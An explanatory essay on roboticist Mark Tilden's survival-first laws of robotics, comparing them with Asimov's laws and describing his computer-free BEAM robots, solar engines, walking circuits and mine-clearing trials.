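# Mark Tilden's Laws of Robotics: Survival First

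## What are Tilden's three laws, and where did they come from?

Under Tilden's three laws of robotics, an autonomous robot should protect its existence, keep access to a source of power, and keep looking for better sources. The roboticist Mark W. Tilden set them out in *The Evolution of Functional Robo-Ecologies* (1993), an essay for the catalogue of Ars Electronica, a festival of art and technology in Linz, Austria. The laws do not mention people, whereas the famous laws of robotics that Isaac Asimov invented for his stories begin with human safety. Tilden pointed out this contrast himself.

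Tilden was born in Britain and raised in Canada. He studied at the University of Waterloo in Ontario and built his first robots while working there. He then moved to Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in New Mexico, where he told the robotics journalist Joanne Pransky he was "the entire robotics department" for a decade. It was probably closer to eight years, since the 1993 essay still places him at Waterloo and Jon Excell's *Toy story*, a magazine profile from about 2006, has him leaving Los Alamos in 2001. He went to WowWee, a Hong Kong toy company whose staff had seen him in late-night television documentaries. His best-known product there was Robosapien, a walking humanoid toy that sold in the millions and, according to Robohub's *BEAM Robotics with Mark Tilden* (2012), ran on 28 transistors.

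The toys grew out of BEAM robotics, Tilden's style of building simple robots. BEAM stands for Biology, Electronics, Aesthetics and Mechanics, though Matt Foerschler (1994), an early enthusiast, remembered the A as "Art". The robots used mostly analog parts, which work with continuously varying voltages rather than a computer's ones and zeros. Paul Trachtman's *Redefining Robots* describes Tilden at Los Alamos wiring together resistors, capacitors and transistors of the sort that any RadioShack sold. Builders could also use scrap. Foerschler described an early solar-powered racer made from Walkman parts, a calculator's solar cell, brass tubing, a piece of printer roller and a handful of electronic components. By 1993 Tilden had nearly forty working machines, most of them solar-powered and smaller than a telephone. Some had been running for over three years, and none had needed a processor.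 Whether such a robot keeps moving depends largely on whether it can find light, which makes the laws easier to understand.

### The wording of the laws

Asimov's laws first appeared together in his 1942 short story "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot to injure people or, "through inaction", let them come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two. Because the laws are strictly ranked, a robot would walk into a fire if ordered to, but would refuse if obeying meant hurting someone.

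Asimov built plots around the laws, and in many of his stories a robot follows them and still goes wrong. In "Runaround", a robot on Mercury has a casually worded order to fetch selenium from a pool and an unusually strong drive to avoid damage. It ends up circling the pool at the distance where the order and the drive cancel out. The stories also interested engineers. According to Roger Clarke's study of the laws, Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot, traced his fascination with robots to *I, Robot*, the collection that includes "Runaround", and later invited Asimov to write the foreword to his robotics manual.

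Tilden's laws, in the wording of 1993, each came with a version in slang:

1. "A robot must protect its existence at all costs." In slang, "Protect thy ass."
2. "A robot must obtain and maintain access to a power source." In slang, "Feed thy ass."
3. "A robot must continually search for better power sources." In slang, "Look for better real-estate."

Tilden added that Asimov's laws "make for good fiction, but alas, lousy robots". He was still reciting the slang version almost word for word when Excell interviewed him about thirteen years later.

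The two lists share one rule, self-protection, which Tilden moves from last place to first and strips of Asimov's conditions. Asimov had imagined the same change in his story "Robot Dreams", in which a robot reports a dream where the First and Second Laws do not exist and the Third requires only that a robot protect its own existence. The robot psychologist who hears this immediately destroys the robot. Tilden used nearly the same rule as a starting point for design.

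Tilden's laws also lack the clauses Asimov used to settle conflicts between laws. The phrase "at all costs" puts survival first, but the wording doesn't establish whether a robot should keep its power source or search for a better one. A solar robot in good light can keep running where it is, but it may stall if it crosses shade to look for something better. Whoever designs the circuit has to decide how far it should wander. Ars Electronica's summary of Tilden's work likewise treats the laws as guidelines for constructing autonomous devices. On this reading, the word "must" is addressed to the builder, who can wire a robot with no computer so that it tends to behave as the laws require, even though it cannot consult them.

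The 1993 essay is the earliest statement of the laws found so far, but older ones may well exist. Tilden and Michael Smit published an article on BEAM in the magazine *Algorithm* in March 1991, which is where Foerschler first came across the idea. The essay also offers readers a hundred-page guide to the BEAM Robot Olympic Games, the contests Tilden organised for amateur builders. Either the article or the guide could contain an earlier wording. *ROBOT OLYMPICS* (Tilden, 1990), a message he posted to the online discussion network Usenet from Waterloo's hardware lab, doesn't include the laws, but this is weak evidence that they didn't exist yet, since he was passing on other people's account of a contest in Scotland.

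Later copies of the laws often change "a power source" to "its own power source", though it is unclear who made the change. The difference matters slightly because "its own" suggests possession, while the 1993 wording allows any number of robots to share one source. A reader who finds territorial greed in the laws may be relying on a word that was not there in 1993. Tilden put his robots together in what he called a simple "ecology", where they had to deal with one another, and he thought cooperation among them might be inevitable when conditions were easy. He and the physicist Brosl Hasslacher also restated the laws in the mid-1990s. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints that version.

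### The robot butler and the talk by Brooks

In an interview that *Wired* published in September 1994, Tilden explained how he arrived at his approach. In 1982 he had built a robot butler and run it on Asimov's rules. The robot retreated from everything and hid from his cat. Then in October 1989 he heard a talk by Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and decided to build robots with no computer in them.

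Brooks was then arguing against the standard design for an intelligent robot, in which a computer takes in sensor readings, builds a model of the surroundings, uses the model to plan an action, and only then sends commands to the motors. Brooks removed the modelling and planning steps. According to the Computer History Museum's *Robot insects*, his robots relied on insect-like reflexes in place of a central "brain". His method, which he called the subsumption architecture, is a stack of simple behaviours, each of which connects sensors to motors more or less directly. A higher layer, such as wandering, can override a lower one, such as avoiding obstacles, but the lower layer keeps working if the higher one fails. His laboratory built the six-legged walker Genghis, which won the prize for behaviour at the Scottish contest whose results Tilden relayed in 1990. Brooks still ran his layers on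 small processors, which Tilden also removed.

The dates fit this part of the story. Tilden's essay mentions an event in April 1993 and describes the work as three years old and part-time, so it would have begun within months of the talk. Brooks's influence is harder to check. *Inspiration to Evolve*, an article on robot competitions, dates Tilden's first designs to about the time Brooks began promoting subsumption, which is equally consistent with the two working in parallel. The evidence that Brooks influenced Tilden is Tilden's own word, and he had no obvious reason to make it up.

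The butler story deserves more suspicion. Tilden was recalling a single machine twelve years later, and no description of its program or sensors seems to have surfaced. He was also a practised performer, who advised young roboticists in his interview with Pransky to learn to talk to a camera. His story also changed. By the time he spoke to Excell, he was describing "robots like that" instead of a single butler, and they no longer ran away but sat in the middle of the room, "so scared of doing anything that might upset you". A program that made a robot retreat would not necessarily make it sit still.

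A second cat story adds to the confusion. *Cats vs. Robots*, an online repost of a *New Scientist* item, describes a carpet-cleaning robot that Tilden kept finding in the middle of his lounge, going in circles. He ran diagnostics and rebuilt the robot without success, then discovered that the cat was involved when he spent a weekend at home. This story concerns a different fault and does not involve Asimov.

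Even if the butler did behave as Tilden remembered, Asimov's laws need not be to blame. To apply the First Law, a robot has to identify the people in a room, predict how each of its possible movements would affect them, and recognise which of those effects would count as harm. No home-built robot of 1982 could do any of this. At best, it could detect that something was nearby. Its builder would therefore have had to use a crude substitute for "harm". The obvious choice is closeness, with the robot backing away from any nearby object, including a cat or a chair, because it might be a person. Because the First Law outranks the Second, a robot in a furnished room would keep backing away and never carry out its orders. It couldn't bring someone a drink, for example, because the substitute rule would prevent it from approaching them.

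That diagnosis is a reconstruction, but it fits both versions of the story. It also suggests that the butler was programmed with at most half of the First Law. A robot that hides doesn't help a person who has fallen down the stairs, so it violates the clause about inaction. If Tilden had programmed the whole law into a robot with the same poor sensors, it would have had no safe move, since approaching a person might injure them and staying away might leave them in danger.

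Asimov had imagined robots that, like Tilden's butler, could not tell a person in danger from a person who was safe, but his robots rushed in where the butler backed off. In "Little Lost Robot", people work near radiation for periods too short for it to hurt them, but it is strong enough to wreck a robot's brain. The robots keep rushing in to save them and are ruined. The people respond by removing the inaction clause from some of the robots, which creates a worse problem, because such a robot could drop a weight over someone's head, knowing it could catch it in time, and then choose not to.

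So the butler is better evidence of the difficulty of applying Asimov's laws than of a flaw in the laws themselves. When a rule depends on a concept that a machine cannot apply, the machine follows whatever crude test its builder substituted, and the result may look nothing like the rule. In the butler, "Do not harm people" became "keep away from things". A robot that could recognise people and foresee accidents might have made a decent butler under the same three laws, but no such robot was in prospect in 1993. Tilden wrote that there was still no definitive way to connect reasoning machines to bodies capable of coping with the real world, and that almost every attempt at a truly autonomous robot had failed. His verdict of "lousy robots" was reasonable for the hardware he had, but he had not tested the laws in a machine that understood them.

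Tilden's own laws share some of this difficulty. Taken literally, protecting one's existence "at all costs" requires as much foresight as protecting someone else's, and a solar-powered robot cannot foresee falling off a table. His machines also relied on substitutes, such as moving towards light or changing their step when a leg met resistance. But these substitutes are much closer to what they stand for. Light on a solar cell powers the robot, and a simple circuit can measure it. Errors are also easier to find, because a builder can see when a robot that misjudged its own survival has stopped working, but may not notice that a robot misjudges harm to people until somebody is hurt.

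## How can a robot without a computer follow these laws?

A robot with no processor cannot consult Tilden's laws, so its builder has to build each one into the circuit or the body. LeBouthillier (1999), in *B.E.A.M. Robotics*, explained that Tilden and his associates designed their machines with "propensities towards certain kinds of behaviors" instead of programming them. A mechanical thermostat works similarly. Its metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a switch that turns on the heating, although the strip contains no rule about temperature.

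### The 1995 version of the laws

In their 1995 paper "Living Machines", which Freitas and Merkle summarise, Tilden and Hasslacher restated the laws in terms closer to something a builder can measure. A machine must protect its existence, acquire more energy than it exerts, and exhibit directed motion. The three laws correspond to protection, acquisition and mobility, the axes of what they called a survival space. A builder can use these axes to compare designs such as a solar garden lamp, which acquires energy but has no mobility, and a wind-up toy, which moves but acquires no energy.

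The 1995 wording drops the phrase "at all costs" from the law on self-protection. It replaces the 1993 requirement to keep access to a power source with an energy budget, which is stricter because a robot beside a dim window has access to light but can still run out of energy. It also replaces the search for better power sources with "directed motion", without specifying a destination. A robot that shuttled between two equally bright lamps would satisfy the 1995 wording but not the 1993 wording.

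Taken literally, the energy law also rules out any robot that runs on an ordinary battery, since such a robot spends energy and gathers none. Hasslacher and Tilden explained that machines cannot easily reproduce, "nor would we want them to", so each one has to last for many years. It therefore has to draw power from its surroundings, and because that power may be weak or scarce, it has to store some before it can move.

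### Saving up sunlight

The robot saves energy with a circuit called a solar engine. Images Scientific Instruments, a company that published its own variant, credits Tilden with the original. A solar cell feeds a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge, and the voltage across the capacitor slowly rises. At a set voltage, a trigger circuit connects the capacitor to a motor, which runs until most of the useful charge is gone. The trigger then disconnects the motor, and the capacitor starts filling again. In *The Design of "Living" Biomech Machines*, Tilden (1997) drew a version with two transistors and stressed that it uses very little current before it fires.

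Spiggle's *How I made a solar-powered robot from old fashioned parts* describes a more recent robot of this kind, which sits on a desk and turns to face the light. Indoors, its solar panel supplies 5 to 10 milliamps on a sunny day and less than 0.1 on a cloudy one, but each motor needs about 20. The solar engine switches on at about 3.5 volts and off at about 2.5. The smaller of its two capacitors is 0.33 farads, so each burst releases ½ × 0.33 × (3.5² − 2.5²), or about one joule, enough to run one motor for roughly 16 seconds. Ignoring losses, the panel would need about a minute to replace the charge at 5 milliamps, and nearly an hour at 0.1. The robot therefore rests longer in poor light without being programmed to.

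### Steering towards light

A robot also needs to find light. The simplest method uses two light sensors and two motors with the connections crossed. In Robot Room's *Appetizer Solar Robot*, the left sensor trips the right motor. When the left side is brighter, the right motor pushes the right side forward and the robot turns left, towards the light. *Light Constructions* (Bains, 1999) describes a related circuit that Tilden and his colleagues built with two sensors and one motor. The motor turned the device until both sensors received the same brightness, then stopped. The team was preparing a version for a small Swedish satellite, as a backup way to keep its solar cells pointed at the sun.

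Crossed sensors only compare the light on one side of the robot with the light on the other. They will lead it to the brightest part of the patch of light it is already in, but not across a dark floor to a brighter window. The robot needs some tendency to wander to get there.

The neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter had built robots with both tendencies about forty years earlier. His "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie, were small three-wheeled machines that he showed to the press in Bristol in 1949. In *The Design of M. Speculatrix*, Walter (1953) counted two receptors (a light sensor and a touch switch), two nerve cells (vacuum tubes) and two effectors (a driving motor and a steering motor) in each tortoise. The light sensor turned with the front wheel, so the two always faced the same way. In the dark, the steering motor kept rotating the wheel and the tortoise looped slowly around the room. When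 moderate light reached the sensor, the steering stopped and the tortoise drove towards the light at full speed. Close to a bright lamp, the steering started again and the tortoise swerved away, and it could then drift towards another light.

In Walter's tortoise, touch overrode light. A bump closed a switch that made the two tubes oscillate, so the tortoise alternately pushed and turned until it was clear of the obstacle. While the tubes oscillated, they could not amplify the signal from the light sensor, so the tortoise ignored any lamp in view. Walter had ranked one behaviour above another without writing a rule, and a builder could settle conflicts between Tilden's laws the same way.

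The evidence that the tortoises could recharge themselves is weaker. Walter gave them a hutch with a light and a battery charger, and claimed that a tortoise with a low battery would no longer turn away from the bright light inside. According to *Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015), there is no record of this working, and neither a restored tortoise nor modern replicas have done it. In *The first biologically inspired robots*, Holland examined a newsreel in which Elsie heads straight for her hutch and concluded that somebody had almost certainly disabled the steering. A surviving photograph traces her path into the hutch, but it doesn't show that a low battery caused her to go there.

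Walter was a forerunner of Tilden but may not have influenced him. When Tilden, Hasslacher and colleagues described the origins of their approach in *Autonomous Biomorphic Robots as Platforms for Sensors* (1996), they credited Brooks and the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg but did not mention Walter. Still, a notice above Elsie's hutch in 1949 read "Please do not feed these machines", and when Trachtman visited Los Alamos about fifty years later, the sign on Tilden's laboratory door read "Please Don't Feed The Robots".

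### Walking with a nervous network

Legs are harder to control than wheels because several motors have to work in order. Tilden's solution was the nervous network, a loop of simple pulse circuits. *Adaptive robotic nervous systems and control circuits therefor*, his patent, describes a version for a robot with four legs and two motors per leg. Each circuit receives an electrical pulse, delays it, and passes it on. The delay depends on how quickly a small capacitor charges through a resistor. With the parts Tilden recommended, it lasts between a quarter of a second and a second.

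A pulse can travel indefinitely around a ring of four of these circuits. As it goes round, it sets off a separate chain of pulse circuits for each leg in turn. The chain pushes the leg back, lifts it, swings it forward and lowers it. With one pulse in the ring, the legs move one at a time and the robot crawls. With two, the legs move in pairs and it can trot. A pulse that arrives at an occupied circuit immediately pushes the earlier pulse onward, so two pulses can never occupy neighbouring circuits and the ring cannot hold three. This also lets the ring return to a regular rhythm after a disturbance.

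A sensor changes the walk by applying a small voltage to one of the pulse circuits, which shortens or lengthens that circuit's delay. If the legs on one side then take longer strides than those on the other, the robot turns.

A motor can also serve as a sensor. When a leg meets resistance, its motor draws more current, which alters the timing of the pulse circuit that drives it. The change spreads around the ring to the other legs. In a telephone interview that accompanies an online copy of Trachtman's article, Tilden said that ordinary robots depend on delicate sensors that need protection, whereas a robot that uses its motors as sensors can go in a dishwasher. He dated the circuit to 1988, a year before he heard Brooks's talk.

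The robot Walkman, which used this arrangement, had four legs, weighed 0.7 kilograms, ran on a battery and carried five touch sensors and two light sensors. In Tilden's list of its parts, 8 transistors form the nervous network, 4 process signals and 22 drive the motors. These add up to 34, although he put the total at 32. He also wrote that 12 transistors were enough to control and operate a capable insect-like walker, but in Walkman 12 covers only the network and the signal processing, and the robot also needed the motor transistors to move.

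Trachtman watched Tilden put one of Walkman's hind legs in the hole of a thick roll of tape. The trapped leg began to lift higher and more slowly while the free hind leg took many quick steps. Eventually the leg rose over the rim and the robot walked off. Tilden put it back, and this time it escaped on the third lift. He told Trachtman that Walkman got out faster on a repeat attempt "two out of three times", because the rhythm in the circuit takes a while to fade and acts as a very short memory.

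The escape is easy to accept, because a leg that keeps changing its stroke will probably clear a low rim eventually. The claim that the robot remembers is more doubtful. If each escape were pure luck, the second would still be faster than the first about half the time, and it would take several dozen trials to distinguish half from two-thirds with any confidence. Tilden doesn't appear to have published results from that many trials, or to have tried the same trap with a robot whose gait ignored the load on its legs.

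Hasslacher and Tilden did offer a mathematical account of the changing gait, in notes from 1995 that Tilden attached to his 1997 paper. They treated the pulse circuits as coupled oscillators and illustrated their behaviour with a standard equation known as the circle map:

θ′ = θ + Ω − (k/2π) sin(2πθ)

Here θ is the point one oscillator has reached in its cycle each time the other completes a cycle, and θ′ is the point it reaches the next time. Ω is the ratio of the oscillators' natural frequencies, and k is the strength of the coupling between them. When k is zero, each oscillator keeps its own rhythm. As k rises towards 1, they increasingly lock into simple ratios, such as one beat to two, and remain locked even if Ω shifts slightly. Hasslacher and Tilden proposed that the outside world changes k by loading the motors. A robot under strain would then jump from one locked rhythm to another,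 changing its gait. When k is above 1, more than one rhythm can be stable, and the circuit's recent history determines which one it settles into. They thought this might explain the apparent memory.

The account can explain why a gait is steady on a clear floor and changes when a leg sticks. But Hasslacher and Tilden conceded that writing equations of motion for the actual machines was difficult, perhaps impossible, so the circle map is an analogy for Walkman's behaviour, not a tested model. Tilden told Arthur (1996), in *Minesweeping robots apply to the US Army*, that once a robot has more than about eight transistors, its exact behaviour becomes unpredictable, though its goals stay the same. A builder can give such a robot a tendency to free itself or head for light, but can't guarantee what it will do on a given occasion.

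### When the search for power endangers the robot

Suppose a robot can either keep its current power source or search for a better one. Its solar cell supplies 4 milliwatts and its motor draws 80, so the cell must charge the capacitor for 20 seconds to power each second of movement. A 10-second trip to another part of the room uses 800 millijoules, which the cell takes 200 seconds to supply. If the new spot is twice as bright, the cell supplies an extra 4 milliwatts there, which makes up for the energy used on the trip after another 200 seconds.

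The trip gains more energy than it uses if the sun stays put and the robot arrives. But if the capacitor can release only 500 millijoules and the route lies in deep shade, the motor stops after about six seconds and the robot is stranded, because the cell supplies almost nothing. Even safe trips may use more energy than they gain. If only one in four finds a brighter spot and the others find more of the same light, the robot uses an average of 3,200 millijoules per success and needs 800 seconds in the bright spot to recover that energy.

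So a robot that follows the law to keep searching can destroy the existence it is supposed to protect "at all costs". Staying put is no safer in the long run, because the sun moves and the bright spot will later be in shadow. The right choice depends on how long the light will last and what lies beyond the shade, and a simple solar robot cannot predict either. Under the 1995 energy law, a trip must at least bring in more energy than it uses, but the robot can pass or fail that test only after it has set off.

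A solar engine makes no such calculation, so the trade-off depends on the parts the builder chose. A larger capacitor can power a robot across a wider shadow, but it takes longer to charge and delays the first move of the day. Spiggle dealt with this by using two capacitors. The small one charges first so that the robot can turn to face the morning sun, and then the panel starts charging the other, which is more than twenty times as large.

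### How long did the robots survive?

Tilden's main evidence for his approach was that his robots kept going. According to the 1993 essay, some had been running for over three years. By 1997 he had built more than two hundred robots, of thirty-five "species", and reported that some had operated continuously for over seven years. The two claims are consistent, since both point to machines from about 1990. A caption in Trachtman's article describes a solar-powered Walkman as "running since 1995".

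These claims are plausible but hard to interpret. A solar robot spends most of its time charging, so seven years of "continuous operation" may include only a few months of movement. Many of the robots were kept in a sandbox beside the laboratory windows, where Tilden could repair them. There seems to be no surviving record of how often he did so or how many of the two hundred failed, so it is unclear whether a few old robots in working order are typical or just lucky.

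Tilden (1995) made a more ambitious proposal for outdoor robots in *Biomorphic Robots as a Persistent Means for Removing Explosive Mines*. Solar-powered walkers would roam minefields and set off the mines by stepping on them. He put their uninterrupted lifetime at ten years, based on how slowly solar cells lose efficiency, but acknowledged in the same passage that data were not yet available.

Tilden and colleagues then took six robots to the Yuma test range, where the army wanted to clear unexploded munitions, and ran them in full sunlight on concrete, sand, gravel and hard-baked soil studded with small rocks. In the early afternoon, the temperature near the ground was between 125 and 150 degrees Fahrenheit (about 52 to 66 degrees Celsius). The first serious weakness to appear was in the solar cells, on which Tilden had based his ten-year estimate. The heat degraded them, and every solar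 robot failed.

The control circuits worked throughout, except for the circuitry that started movement in two of the simpler robots, and the team suspected that the failing solar cells had caused that fault too. When walking, the simpler robots dug themselves into the sand or caught their feet between rocks. The most successful walker on the rough ground at Yuma had padded feet and touch sensors, headed for light, and kept rotating its legs, which usually freed it from obstacles. It also had a battery, which broke the 1995 law on energy.

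The team thought the heat problem was peculiar to the cells it had used and expected to replace them. It may well be right, and one trial of early prototypes is a poor reason to dismiss the whole approach. But the failure shows a risk in using light as a stand-in for survival. A brighter spot is nearly always better in a laboratory, but in a desert it may also be hotter, so a robot that seeks the strongest light could steer itself into the conditions that disable its cells. Walter's tortoises, by contrast, turned away from light that was too bright.

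Bains gave a somewhat kinder account of work at Yuma. The machines "tended not to 'live' very long" in temperatures of up to 165 degrees Fahrenheit, but they did detect and gather some of the munitions. Tilden and colleagues said their own test was only an attempt to build devices that could move and survive in the field, so Bains may have been describing a different trial. Neither account includes how many hours each robot lasted.

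No one seems to have published measurements that would test the laws themselves. Comparing the power a single robot collected with the power it used would have shown whether it met the 1995 requirement. To test whether searching for better light helps a robot survive, Tilden could have compared how long wandering and stationary robots kept running.

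## Did Tilden mean his laws to replace Asimov's?

Tilden rejected Asimov's laws as instructions for building robots, but he did not offer his own as a full substitute. He planned for a builder to first make a robot that could look after itself and then find it something useful to do. His laws covered only the first stage, whereas Asimov's governed finished servants living among people. Tilden doesn't seem to have written any laws for the second stage, which left human safety to whoever built or used the robot.

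Tilden objected partly to the reputation of Asimov's laws. He told Excell that they were a "guess by a fiction writer that has acquired a status effect". Brookings' *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong* makes a similar objection, that the laws are a plot device Asimov invented to drive his stories. Both are right about where the laws came from, but that doesn't mean a robot can do without any rule about people.

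### The two sets side by side

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics* gives Asimov's wording of 1942, which has little in common with Tilden's of 1993:

| Asimov's laws | Tilden's laws |
|---|---|
| Do not injure a human being | No counterpart |
| Do not let a human being come to harm through inaction | No counterpart |
| Obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law | No counterpart |
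| Protect your own existence | Same rule, in first place instead of last |
| Only if this does not conflict with the First or Second Law | "At all costs" |
| No counterpart | Obtain and maintain access to a power source |
| No counterpart | Continually search for better power sources |

Tilden's laws are only partly an inversion of Asimov's. A true inversion would keep all three of Asimov's rules and reverse their order. The robot would protect itself first, obey people when that was safe for it, and avoid hurting people when neither of the other rules conflicted. Such a robot would be dangerous, because an order to hurt someone would outrank the rule against it. But left to itself, it would still step around a sleeping child. A robot that followed only Tilden's laws would have no reason to do so unless a collision might damage it. It would also ignore an order to attack, since it takes no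 orders.

Asimov's "Runaround" shows what can happen when a robot's self-protection gets even slightly more priority. The robot Speedy was so expensive that its makers strengthened its Third Law. Two men send it to fetch selenium, which they need to keep their life support working, and it gets stuck circling the selenium pool. Suppose the order pulls Speedy towards the pool with a constant strength P, while the danger pushes it away with a strength of k/r, where r is its distance from the pool and k is how strongly it avoids damage. The two balance at r = k/P, so doubling k doubles the distance at which Speedy circles, and a more forceful order brings it closer. Asimov gives no such formula, but the men in the story see much the same effect when they put a chemical that could destroy Speedy in its path and it settles into a different route.

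"At all costs" amounts to making k so large that no order could bring the robot near the pool. The robot would not waver as Speedy does, but the men would still have no selenium. In the story, one of them solves the problem by walking out into the deadly heat, because the First Law compels Speedy to rescue him, but that would not work on a robot with Tilden's laws.

Tilden would probably have replied that nobody should send such a robot on an errand. In their 1995 notes, Tilden and Hasslacher described their machines as artificial life forms, "not technically 'workers' as the word robot implies". On that view, a law about obeying orders doesn't apply to them, at least until somebody gives them a job.

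### From wild robots to household robots

Tilden used the term "wild" robot for a machine built only to survive. Once it could survive, it could be "bribed, tricked, or evolved" into a household role and so become domesticated. In their 1996 report from Los Alamos, Tilden and colleagues made this order of work their "linchpin design principle". They wanted builders to start with a robot that could survive under most conditions, without requiring it to do a specific task, and only then adapt it to a purpose.

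Their example was a solar-powered bug that wanders an apartment floor looking for light. If its owner attaches a small brush or wiper, the bug dusts the floor as it moves and uses only a little extra energy. It has no instruction to clean. An ordinary cleaning robot would need to stay charged in order to clean, so its survival would be an instrumental goal, one pursued because it serves another goal. Tilden's bug pursues survival for its own sake and cleans the floor as a by-product.

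The by-product may not be quite what the owner wanted, because a bug that seeks light will spend most of its time on the sunny parts of the floor. Tilden said in Discover's *Biobots* in 2000 that robots were best at jobs such as cleaning under a couch, but a solar-powered light-seeker would avoid that space or stall in it.

For jobs that need more direction, the report proposed adding an instrument. A crab-like robot could carry a sensor that steered it towards metal or high concentrations of nitrogen. The instrument would set the direction, while the body would control how the legs moved over the ground. Builders could then fit the same body with different instruments, including cameras, radiation detectors and chemical sensors.

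Tilden thought that usefulness would come fairly easily. In the 1993 essay, he wrote that he had tried to build purposeless robots and found it hard, because even "the most inane self-contained mechanism" eventually ended up filling a niche. But a niche that keeps a robot running may not be a job that a person wants done. Takeo Kanade, who directed the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *This Is Not Your Father's Robot* (1998) that getting such machines to do particular tasks was hard. The same article describes dozens of Tilden's robots loose in his house, cleaning floors, killing flies and doing kitchen chores. Nobody seems to have measured how well they did these jobs.

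### Sending a survivor into a minefield

The 1995 mine-clearing proposal seems to contradict Tilden's first law. Tilden argued that the only sure way to find and remove a mine is to step on it. A walking robot puts more than twice its weight on each leg as it steps, so a 40-pound (18-kilogram) robot could press down with over 80 pounds, enough to set off a standard mine. Its light body would roll with the blast, and a blast-resistant cone would hold its controls and solar cells. If it lost a leg, it would continue on the others. He suspected that one robot could sweep an acre with 99 percent accuracy in a month of sunny weather, but he was scaling up from prototypes and had no field data.

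The contradiction mostly disappears if the law is addressed to the builder. The builder makes a body that can survive an explosion, and the robot reacts to each explosion after it happens. It never has to decide whether to enter the minefield. Tilden wrote that the robots were not intelligent enough to "understand" where they were and be "wishing they were somewhere else". People could therefore control them with tethers, fences or beacons, which he called methods of "domestication".

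Dusting hardly interferes with survival, so the dusting bug could become better at surviving and go on dusting. A mine-clearing robot, however, is useful only while it cannot detect that the ground ahead is dangerous. If it had a sensor that detected mines, or a memory that linked certain ground with losing legs, the first law would require it to stay away. Tilden regarded memory as one of his machines' strengths and wanted to improve it, but the proposal doesn't cover what would happen if he succeeded.

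People who described Tilden's robots often attributed to them an understanding that he said they lacked. The Christian Science Monitor described one that found a mine and "intentionally stepped on it". In a press account quoted in Stereophile's *Bonding With the Machine*, another lost leg after leg in a test until it was dragging itself along on the last one. Tilden was delighted, but the Army colonel in charge stopped the test because he found it "inhumane". This story is second-hand and may be exaggerated.

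### What kept people safe?

Nothing in Tilden's laws would have stopped the mine-clearing robot from stepping on a person. Fences and tethers were supposed to keep it away from people, and most of his other robots were too small and weak to do much harm. In the telephone interview posted with Trachtman's article, Tilden described a plan to release a thousand robots at the White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, each 12 inches long, 3 inches high and moving at 20 centimetres a second. That is about 0.7 kilometres an hour, perhaps a seventh of walking pace, and anyone who met one could have stepped over it. Even so, when his mother came to stay, he had to put his robots away because she was afraid they would attack her in the night.

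The robots also had no means of planning an attack, and they could not reproduce. Tilden and Hasslacher wanted machines of ordinary size to stay that way. Freitas and Merkle quote their warning that self-reproduction "could be quite dangerous" at small scales with carbon-based materials. In 1993 Tilden described his robot games as an experiment in "forced robo-genetic engineering", with humans as the reproductive medium. Builders would see which designs did well and make more of them, so a design would spread only as long as people chose to copy it.

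The one exception was Hasslacher and Tilden's idea for colonies of micron-scale silicon machines, called tiles. They thought such colonies would be desirable, and that clusters of tiles might copy themselves from a supply of loose ones. They expected this to produce safe, linear growth instead of dangerous exponential growth, but Freitas and Merkle found no details of how the tiles would help to make more of themselves. The safeguard would be the clusters' inability to make new tiles, which would cap the number of copies without making the growth linear. If each cluster used ten tiles and copied itself once per round, the clusters would keep doubling until a thousand tiles ran out during the seventh round.

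Most of these protections weaken as the machines get bigger or smarter. By 1997 some of Tilden's machines were several metres long. About nine years later he told Excell that his group had developed a man-sized robot that people could rent to shop in a distant city, and that it had crashed through the glass window of the office next door. The design called for a human operator, so the crash didn't test the laws, but a robot the size of a telephone probably wouldn't have broken the window by making the same mistake.

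Tilden mostly reassured people by pointing to what robots could not do. In 1993 he promised that his research would not produce "HAL 9000's", after the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but things like robot goldfish and grass-cutting machines that worked as a hive. When Pransky asked him about digital intelligence, he said that giving machine brains a way to act on the world might sound like dystopian fiction, but "there's nothing to fear: they're idiots". That is reasonable if the machines are unintelligent, but the 1993 essay also looked forward to machines "at least as smart as the average simian, and possibly with similar attributes", and apes can injure people.

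He was more worried about armed robots. In *Mark Tilden on "How will robots shape the future of warfare?"* (2013), he predicted that the first broadcast of a humanoid soldier hurting or killing people would be horrific. He recalled being asked, when he worked on machine vision, how a machine could tell soldiers from boy scouts at a distance. He wrote that it couldn't, which was why humans still decided whether to shoot. So he did see the need for something like Asimov's First Law in a dangerous machine, but he wanted a person to apply it.

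In Tilden's defence, his experience with his own robot butler had suggested that a rule protects nobody if the robot cannot apply it. A weak robot, however, is unlikely to hurt people even if it has no concept of harm. This is a good argument for the robots in his sandbox but a poor one for machines strong enough to break a window or set off a mine. The objection still applies to those machines, because the laws give them no reason to avoid hurting anyone.

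### The "silicon species" remark

Some summaries make the three laws sound more ambitious than they were by presenting a remark from a 1994 *Wired* interview as their goal. In it, Tilden described "proctoring a silicon species into sentience, but with full control over the specs". He was answering a question about androids, and he added that the species would be neither plant nor animal but "something else", which fits that question.

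The remark was more than a passing joke, though. The phrase "proctoring an artificial life form" already appears in the 1993 essay, and Tilden was still using the verb when he told Pransky that people had to "proctor bots from lesser to greater", by which he seems to have meant something like supervising their development. The 1995 notes list as a "Big Question" whether designing for survival could be enough to produce complex learning, and they include a sketch of Nito, a 212-transistor robot for exploring more complex networks. Sentience was therefore a real ambition, but even Tilden considered it an open question whether the survival approach could achieve it. The laws themselves require only that a robot protect itself and find power.

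### What customers wanted

Tilden told *Discover* that he and his colleagues had built domesticated robots that cleared mines and cut grass without needing any programming, but nobody bought them. He said people wanted a robot with a human personality, a "faultless Commander Data, wearing an apron", who pushed a broom and fetched beer. Data is the obliging android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, so customers were asking for something very like Asimov's servant.

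Tilden's toys came somewhat closer to that servant. His B.I.O.-Bugs, four-legged toys that Hasbro released in 2001, could roam on their own or under remote control. According to a *New York Times* article by Barnaby Feder, reposted on Slashdot's *Robot Maker Mark Tilden*, Hasbro had part of the analog network converted to digital functions on a microprocessor to make the toy harder for competitors to copy. Tilden said he got "about 80 percent" of what he wanted.

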